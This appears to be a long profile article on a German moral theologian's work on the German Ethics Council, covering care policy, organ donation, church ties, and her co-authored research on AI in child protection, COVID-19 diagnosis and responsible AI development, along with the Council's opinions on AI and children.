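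About 86 per cent of people in need of care in Germany live at home, where relatives, friends and neighbours provide most of the care. Most of these carers are women, and health economists value their work at around 206 billion euros a year. The Council recommends relief services in every region, advice that is easy to get, and better-targeted compensation for carers' financial losses. It wants the government to create a legal basis for master's-level nursing roles, such as community health nurses, who could do preventive work and support families.

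It also recommends that homes and care services develop an "ethics culture", in which staff can discuss moral conflicts openly and no nurse has to make rationing decisions alone. At the hearing, Vogler and Bernd Trost, a regional manager of homes for the elderly, had both asked for regular discussions of difficult cases, and Trost had added that somebody has to pay for them.

The minimum is the boldest part of the opinion and the hardest to apply. Suppose one nurse is on duty at night with too many residents. She may have to exhaust herself to give them all decent care, so either she or they will fall below the minimum. A rule that forbids both outcomes doesn't help her decide what to do. It makes more sense as a demand on those who decide about staffing and money, and its practical effect will depend on whether they pay for it. Riedel addressed it to them when she said that politicians are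 responsible for creating the conditions for good care.

The main ideas of the January 2025 proposal survived almost two years of discussion: the caring society, attention to both kinds of carer, and the refusal to treat care mainly as a cost. Schlögl-Flierl was one of four people who proposed them and one of three who led the group, but the published record does not distinguish her contribution from that of Riedel, who specialises in this field. Her research on nursing homes and advance care planning makes her an obvious choice for the role.

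### Organ donation: a position of her own

Her personal view is clearer on organ donation. In Germany, doctors may take organs after death only if the person consented in advance or the family consents afterwards. Some members of the Bundestag and some state governments want an opt-out system, under which every adult counts as a donor after brain death unless they objected while alive. Near the end of 2025, 8,199 people were waiting for an organ, compared with 985 donors.

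The Council invited members of the Bundestag to an online discussion of the proposal on 17 March 2026, where four Council members argued for or against it. According to the Council, Schlögl-Flierl opposed the proposal, saying that silence does not amount to consent and that informed consent should remain the guiding principle, out of respect for the autonomy of those concerned. She suggested that the state should inform people better, or ask them when it issues a driving licence, as some other countries do.

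Jochen Sautermeister, also a moral theologian, who reviewed her dissertation in 2009, took the other side. He considered an opt-out rule compatible with self-determination and hoped it would lead to a culture of solidarity and, in time, to more organs. Frister supported it too, because having to register an objection is a much smaller burden than the suffering of people waiting for an organ.

Schlögl-Flierl is right that silence can mean many things, such as ignorance, procrastination or fear of the subject. Her argument works well against anyone who defends the opt-out rule as a kind of presumed consent. It is less effective against Frister, whose position does not depend on treating silence as consent. He can say that the state may ask people to speak up if they object, because lives depend on it. To answer him, she would have to show why consent after death outweighs those lives. Her driving-licence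 proposal avoids part of the dispute, since it would get more people to decide without assuming their answer. But it would mainly reach the young, and many older people who got their licences long ago would never be asked.

### Church posts and ethics committees

Since 2016 Schlögl-Flierl has advised the bioethics sub-commission of the German Bishops' Conference, the assembly of Germany's Catholic bishops. The sub-commission is part of the conference's Doctrinal Commission and deals with subjects such as embryo research and assisted dying. Advisers contribute expert knowledge to the bishops, who decide what the Church will say.

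She became a corresponding member of the Pontifical Academy for Life in 2023. Pope John Paul II founded the academy in 1994 to study questions of medicine, law and ethics that affect human life, and to inform and train people in them. The pope appoints the ordinary members, while corresponding members are less closely tied to the academy. Neither can settle Church teaching, but under the academy's 2016 statutes, members are expected to defend the value of life and human dignity in a way that agrees with that teaching.

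Her two posts on ethics committees in Augsburg are secular. A university's ethics committee examines research projects before they begin, to protect the people who take part. A hospital's clinical ethics committee advises on individual cases, for instance when a family and the doctors disagree about whether to continue treatment, but leaves the decision to those responsible. She is a co-opted member of the hospital committee, meaning the committee itself chose to add her.

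### Do theologians belong on a state council?

Secular humanists in Germany object that religion has too much weight on the Council, and its membership gives their objection some support. In 2020, six of the 24 members were theologians (three Catholic, two Protestant and one Muslim), and in July 2026 five of the 23 were. Nearly half of Germans now belong to no religious community, and no group of members represents them as such.

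The objection also concerns independence. The Act excludes members of parliaments and governments but does not mention church office. In January 2026, the German Ethics Council (2026) listed among its members Bernhard Felmberg, the military bishop who leads the Protestant chaplaincy in the German armed forces. The conservative CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag had nominated him to succeed Petra Bahr, a Protestant regional bishop. A bishop speaks for a church that tries to influence laws on abortion and assisted suicide, so critics may reasonably ask why that church should also help advise lawmakers.

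One reason theologians sit on the council is that the law names theological concerns among those that members represent, but this does not settle whether theologians should be there. Bahr argued in the 2020 leaflet that theological ethics has a place because basic Christian convictions have shaped the country's moral understanding of itself and will continue to challenge it. That is a good reason to study those convictions but a weak one for reserving seats, since Roman law and the Enlightenment also shaped the country. The argument also gives no reason to include Muslim members.

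Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, a Catholic theologian, made a better case in the same leaflet. He wrote that in a plural society, claims about what is good need arguments that can convince everyone, and that he wanted to contribute to this as a theologian. On this view, faith gives theologians no special authority, and the others can judge them by their arguments. A critic can still ask why the Council needs theologians rather than more philosophers. The most plausible reply is practical. Many citizens are religious, and a council that advises all citizens should include people who know how religious citizens think.

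The organ donation debate supports Lob-Hüdepohl's view. Two Catholic moral theologians gave members of parliament opposite advice, and both argued from self-determination, a principle any secular colleague could accept. This counts against the fear that theologians vote as a bloc. But the Catholic Church permits organ donation and leaves room for disagreement about the rules. Embryo research would be a harder test, because the Church's teaching on it is much firmer.

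Schlögl-Flierl advises bishops but, unlike Felmberg, holds no office that requires her to speak for them. She discloses both church posts in her declaration of interests for the Council's website. *Abfrage Interessenerklärung* also lists her chair, two university research networks on AI and a completed research project for the Federal Ministry of Health. She put the church posts under membership of boards and advisory bodies, and left the heading for work with interest groups blank. This follows the wording of the form, which mentions corporations under public law under the heading she used, and the churches in Germany have that legal status. A reader who regards the Catholic Church as an interest group might have put the posts under the heading she left blank.

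The form does not cover her chair, which is probably the more important tie, because an adviser can resign, whereas her chair depended on a bishop's clearance. The chair is the first thing to consider in judging her independence. The second is whether she is willing to depart from Church teaching in print, as she did to some extent in her article on abortion law.

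## What has she written and said about artificial intelligence?

Schlögl-Flierl came to artificial intelligence through medicine and social work. Her main texts on it are about professionals who use AI when making decisions about other people, and about the developers who build the systems. She wrote all of them with colleagues, most often Paula Ziethmann. The University of Augsburg's *Persons* page lists Ziethmann at Schlögl-Flierl's chair as a research assistant at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. The German Ethics Council has published two texts on AI during Schlögl-Flierl's membership, but the philosopher Judith Simon was a spokesperson for both.

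### How AI entered her work

Schlögl-Flierl has been a principal investigator since 2022 at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies, a joint centre of the University of Augsburg, the Munich School of Philosophy and the Technical University of Munich. The University of Augsburg also lists her as a participant in one of its pilot projects, on AI in diagnostic imaging. Such software typically marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to check.

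Her profile on the German Ethics Council's website was slow to include her work on AI. An older version lists the environment and reproductive medicine as the subjects on which journalists could contact her, and mentions neither AI nor the Center. It must date from 2023 or later, since it includes her appointment to the Pontifical Academy for Life. The current version adds AI ethics to her areas of focus, and three of its eleven selected publications are about AI. All three appeared in 2024, with Ziethmann as a co-author.

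Augsburg also has a research network for AI in industrial production, probably one of the two AI networks listed in her declaration of interests. In September 2025 she discussed AI in industry with Markus Sause of the University of Augsburg and Sicco Lehmann-Brauns of Siemens at the DLD Future Hub, a technology conference in Munich. The conference organiser described the session as being about machines and human experts working together, not about replacing people.

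### An algorithm in child protection

Schlögl-Flierl's fullest argument about AI is in a 2024 volume edited by Michael Reder and Christopher Koska. *How can AI support social work?*, from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital change, presents a project by Reder and Koska on whether an algorithm can help staff at German youth welfare offices act ethically. These offices must assess the risk whenever they learn of serious signs that a child is in danger, and they began 197,800 such assessments in 2021, according to bidt.

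In *Addressing the needs and demands of child welfare*, Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann accept that human judgement, too, is often a source of discrimination and that AI may help short-staffed offices. They do not claim that people should make child welfare decisions without it, and they ask what must be in place before an office uses it.

Their main cautionary example is a New Zealand model for predicting child maltreatment. Researchers there linked benefit records to child-protection records for 57,986 children, about a third of those born between January 2003 and June 2006. They used 70 per cent of the sample to identify 132 variables about the child, family and neighbourhood that were associated with confirmed maltreatment, and tested the model on the other 30 per cent. Each time a family began a new period on benefits, the model gave the child a score from 1 to 10. A score of 9 or 10 was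 meant to lead to intensive intervention, which would have affected about one child in twenty in the whole population. After serious objections, the authorities did not use the model.

Philip Gillingham, a social work researcher in Queensland, pointed out that it relied on how long a family had received benefits, whether the parent was single, and whether child-protection services had dealt with the family before. The first two are signs of poverty, and most poor or single parents do not mistreat their children. The third can reinforce itself, because an unfounded report raises the family's score, which makes another investigation more likely.

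As a first set of precautions, Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann take up several safeguards that the philosopher Tim Dare suggested. Experienced professionals should decide how to respond to a score, they should know that the model can misjudge families, and any intervention should intrude as little as possible. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann also mention a higher threshold for intervention. It would spare more families a false alarm but miss more children in danger, a drawback they do not discuss.

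Their own contribution is to look at the problem through an ethics of vulnerability. Besides the vulnerability that everyone shares and that some situations increase, they describe a kind that institutions cause, as the pandemic rules did for nursing-home residents. They also see something positive in vulnerability, because it makes people open to others. In a child-protection case, they count the child, the family, the social worker, the state and even the programmers as vulnerable. This draws attention to people, especially the social worker, whom a debate about accuracy would overlook. But if everyone involved is vulnerable, calling them so does not settle whose needs come first when they conflict.

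Suppose a neighbour reports a single mother to an office that uses a tool like the one in New Zealand. She has lived on benefits for years, somebody once reported her without good reason, and the tool gives her a high score. The two authors think social workers should know that her poverty and the old report raised the score, and should treat it as a prompt to rethink their own impressions. The authors would also rename the result "high priority" instead of "high risk", so that it suggests a family in need of help more than a suspect.

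The social worker then has to gather information that the tool cannot provide. German law already requires several specialists to assess the danger together. They must involve the parents and the child unless this would put the child at risk, and must see the child and the home in person if they consider it professionally necessary. A visitor may notice a smell in the flat, or realise that a child who says he wants to stay is under pressure to say so. Schlögl-Flierl and her co-authors therefore leave the decision with the social worker, in consultation with colleagues and supervisors.

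They have some evidence that this helps. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use an AI score to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The gap between the rates at which staff opened investigations for Black and white children was 9 per cent, but would have been 20 per cent if they had followed the algorithm alone. The staff looked at each case as a whole and made allowances for the tool's limits. However, a smaller gap doesn't show that they found more of the children who were in danger, so the study is stronger evidence that human judgement limits discrimination than that it protects children better.

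In the hardest case, which Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann raise themselves, the worker decides against the algorithm's recommendation and the child then comes to harm. The public will ask why she ignored the warning. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann say that decision and responsibility must not be separated, but they do not say how an office should treat her afterwards. Without some arrangement for this, human responsibility may mean little more than that a person gets the blame. A worker who expects to be blamed will find it safer to follow the score, even if she is formally free to reject it. An office could ask for written reasons whether she follows the score or rejects it, and stand by her if the reasons were good.

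They also propose a use of AI that would shift attention away from individual families. An authority could analyse its data to see how poverty, single parenthood and other disadvantages combine, and change its services accordingly. This fits their complaint that risk scores make poor families look solely responsible for their situation. It would still require a lot of data about those families, so their worry about surveillance would remain.

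### Diagnosing COVID-19 from routine blood values

The medical case is simpler because a laboratory can later check the tool's result. *The AI ethics of digital COVID-19 diagnosis* (Bartenschlager, Gassner and colleagues, 2024) discusses COVIDAL, a program that estimates from routine blood values, such as C-reactive protein and haemoglobin, whether a patient has COVID-19. Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann wrote the paper with four others, including a lawyer, a hospital doctor and specialists in hospital operations. They imagine an app for emergency departments, which existed only as a prototype, and compare it with the usual tests, mostly using figures from Augsburg's university hospital and the manufacturers.

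| Method | Time to result | Share of infected patients detected | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR test | about 300 minutes | 97–99% | about €15 |
| Rapid antigen test | about 20 minutes | 50–60% | about €15 |
| COVIDAL | about 60 minutes | 70–90% | about €2.60 |

The program is cheap because the hospital takes the blood anyway. But these figures do not show how many uninfected patients it would flag. A hospital would also need to know that, because each one might take up an isolation room.

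Researchers had proposed many such programs, but hospitals hardly used them. Bartenschlager and colleagues think AI ethics can help close this gap. They use the term to mean that people should reflect on the values that go into a system while they design, build and use it, not that machines should be taught to act morally. This is difficult because different people write the learning algorithm, train the model on data and put it to use, often at different times, so nobody may have an overview of the values involved. They therefore want ethical requirements, drawn from policy papers such as the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, to give all the disciplines a common basis. They ask how to use this tool responsibly, whereas most earlier work dealt with whether to use a digital tool at all.

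When a patient has a fever, the app shows the doctor a probability of infection, a positive or negative verdict, and the blood values behind it. It supports the doctor's decision but does not replace it. The authors hope that showing the values will ease concerns about trust and explanation. A doctor can use them to spot an obvious error, such as a value that belongs to another patient, but can't see how the program weighed them. A doctor who disagrees with the verdict would still do best to order a PCR test, and the app may be most useful for deciding whom to isolate while waiting for the result.

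In 2024, Schlögl-Flierl, Ziethmann and S. Friedrich also published an article on synthetic data in medicine. Synthetic data are artificial patient records that a computer generates to resemble real ones statistically. Researchers can share them with less risk to patients' privacy, but they may reproduce the gaps and distortions of the original records. According to its subtitle, the article is about resilience in the new relationships between humans and machines. Another article, by Ziethmann and Schlögl-Flierl (2024), in *Verantwortung im Feld der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*, has a subtitle that describes responsibility in AI as a big subject put into practice in small parts, a description that also fits the COVID-19 paper.

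### Four ideas for developers

In the child-welfare chapter and the COVID-19 paper, the person who uses the tool has to make up for its weaknesses. "Responsible AI, ethics, and the AI lifecycle" (Elia, Ziethmann and colleagues, 2025) starts earlier, with the people who plan, build and test the tool. Miriam Elia, a computer scientist at Augsburg, led this work. According to the University of Augsburg's *Holistic approach to responsible AI* (2025), Schlögl-Flierl was one of four co-authors who supported her.

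Elia and colleagues start from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and places strict duties on providers of high-risk ones, for example in medicine and education. They argue that many risks come from human decisions made along the way, often without anyone noticing. They propose four ideas for a team to keep in mind from the first plan until it takes the system out of service.

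Generalisability means the system works reliably for everyone it is meant for, so a program that detects skin diseases must recognise them on dark skin as well as fair. Adaptability means it can cope with change, such as a pandemic or a warmer climate. Translationality concerns the workplace, including existing equipment and the training staff will need.

The fourth idea, transversality, is new to the field and is about bias. Elia and colleagues think the terms "bias" and "fairness" are too narrow. A bias in the technical sense can be harmless or even useful, and talk of fairness tends to leave out technical errors that have nothing to do with discrimination. They borrow the term "transversality" from the philosopher Wolfgang Welsch, who held that modern societies contain many forms of rationality, each with its own logic, and that the task of reason is to move between them without forcing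 them into one system. In a hospital project, a statistician, a doctor and a lawyer may each see a different problem in the same result, and they need to explain those problems to each other.

The university gives the example of a medical program that has learned from too few female patients, so its results for women are less reliable. The developers should collect more data from women, and in the meantime a pop-up should warn the staff. The warning is accurate, but it leaves the doctor to deal with the problem without knowing in which direction the result may be wrong or what to do about it. The social worker with a doubtful risk score is in much the same position.

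It is also unclear what the new word adds, since the advice in the example would be the same if the developers called the problem bias. More usefully, Elia and colleagues propose making ethics training a regular part of each project and suggest that one person could coordinate its ethical questions. This would at least make somebody responsible for asking about missing data before the system reaches a patient.

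### How much of this is theology?

Schlögl-Flierl calls theology her foundation, but very little of it is visible in her texts on AI. In the child-welfare chapter, she and Ziethmann call the ethics of vulnerability "more theological, but not exclusive". They cite theologians for the idea that vulnerability opens people to one another, but also the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, who distinguishes similar kinds of vulnerability without theology. They do not argue from God, scripture or Church teaching. The closest they come is a remark, taken from Björn Görder, that charity, empathy and loyalty cannot be translated into algorithms.

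The other texts rely on policy papers, European law and Welsch's philosophy. All this is ordinary applied ethics that a secular colleague could have written, partly because six people from several disciplines writing an article together need premises they all share. Church bodies have taken a similar approach to AI. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose principles, such as transparency and impartiality, were general enough for Microsoft and IBM to sign.

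Her theological training may still have influenced what she looks for. The idea that people decide within relationships and institutions also recurs in her work on egg donation and the climate. But the argument about the social worker is just as strong for a reader who doesn't know that a theologian helped write it.

### *Mensch und Maschine*

The Council published its long opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine* ("humans and machines"), on 20 March 2023. Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, had requested it in October 2020. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon (2023) set out the opinion's main ideas in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*. Alena Buyx chaired the Council at the time, and Simon and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin were the working group's spokespersons.

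The opinion applies one test to every use of AI. Handing a task to a machine should widen human agency and authorship (people's ability to act and to shape their own lives) and must not narrow them. AI must not replace human beings. Simon added that the same system can widen one person's options and narrow another's, so the Council has to ask who gains and who loses. For example, a program that ranks benefit claims may save an official time but make it harder for a claimant to explain an unusual case.

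Over some 300 pages, the Council applied the test to four fields. In medicine, it welcomed AI for research and diagnosis but warned that doctors could lose skills. It held that even a severe staff shortage does not justify replacing doctors completely. In schools, it held that a program may take over vocabulary drills or arithmetic but must not damage the relationship between teacher and pupil. It also criticized systems that monitor a whole class. In public communication, it was concerned about platforms that select content to keep people watching, and raised the idea of a publicly run alternative.

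The fourth field, public administration, is closest to Schlögl-Flierl's chapter on child welfare. Simon warned that decision systems can pick up existing inequalities from the data and entrench them, and that authorities may come to care more about avoiding danger or saving money than about what a particular person needs. Even if software gives a 99 per cent probability that somebody will commit a crime, officials can never know whether that person belongs to the other one per cent. This is a strong objection to punishing people on the basis of a forecast, but a weaker one to offering help, since a family loses little by getting an unnecessary offer of childcare.

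The Council also asked whether a machine could ever have intelligence equal to a human's, or act with intentions in the full sense, and concluded that it could not. Nida-Rümelin explained that human reason cannot be separated from the human body, and that people can neither hand their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. This view concerns what intention and responsibility are, so better machine performance alone would not refute it. For the same reason, it offers little reassurance about very capable AI, which could do great harm whether or not philosophers credit it with intentions. In the child-welfare chapter, Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann are concerned with stigma, surveillance and the loss of professional skill, not with people losing control of such systems.

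The DLD speaker page credits Schlögl-Flierl with contributing to the opinion but gives no details, so no particular passage can be attributed to her. The chapter on child welfare is a better source for her views on AI in public administration.

### Chatbots and the protection of children

In 2026 the German Ethics Council returned to AI in an ad hoc opinion that was mainly about social media. Julia Klöckner, the Bundestag's president, had asked whether Germany should ban children from social media. The opinion, *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World*, published on 11 June, advised against a general minimum age, partly because the debate leaves out generative AI, which produces text and images.

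By 2025, 84 per cent of young people in Germany were using AI tools such as ChatGPT, up from 38 per cent two years earlier, mostly for schoolwork and looking things up. More than a quarter of those aged 10 to 17 used chatbots several times a week or every day. The Council thinks these tools can be as dangerous for children as social media, and sometimes more so. Children may learn less if a chatbot does their work, and may grow emotionally dependent on it. Despite providers' efforts, chatbots still sometimes give harmful advice, for instance about self-harm. People can also use image generators to make pornographic pictures and blackmail children with them.

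The Council cites a survey in which children under severe psychological and social stress reported stronger attachment to chatbots. They more often said that they used one to feel less lonely, or that it understood them better than a person did. This suggests that the children most attached to chatbots are also those whom bad advice could hurt most. It doesn't show that chatbots make children lonely, because lonely children may be more likely to turn to them.

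Existing law does not fully protect children who use chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act protects minors on platforms that publish their users' content, which excludes private conversations with a chatbot. The AI Act has no explicit and easily workable rules for protecting children. The German states' treaty on youth protection in the media does not fully cover systems whose answers depend only on what the user types. The Council therefore recommends extending the treaty and creating new European rules for generative AI, modelled on the Digital Services Act, with protection that depends on the risk.

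The German Ethics Council's press release on the opinion, *No blanket social media ban for children and teenagers* (2026), also warns that children shut out of social media might turn to chatbots, which are even less well regulated. Frister and Simon explained the position at the press conference (*Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme „Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung“*, 2026). Simon compared a ban to driving a lawnmower over a vegetable patch to get rid of the dandelions.

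The point about chatbots is a good argument against a ban that covers only social media, but not against a wider one. In November 2025 the European Parliament had already backed age limits for social media, video platforms and AI chatbots. The Council has to rely on its other reasons to oppose that proposal: children of the same age differ in maturity, they need practice with digital media, and parents should decide. Leaving the decision to parents depends on their knowing what their children are doing online. The Council admits that some do not, and proposes age checks on the device as a second safeguard.

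The opinion is by the whole Council, with Simon as its spokesperson, and Schlögl-Flierl's part in it is not on record. It raises a concern also found in her work on child protection. The Council puts the main duty on the companies that design chatbots, much as Elia and colleagues want developers to deal with a system's faults before a doctor or patient has to.
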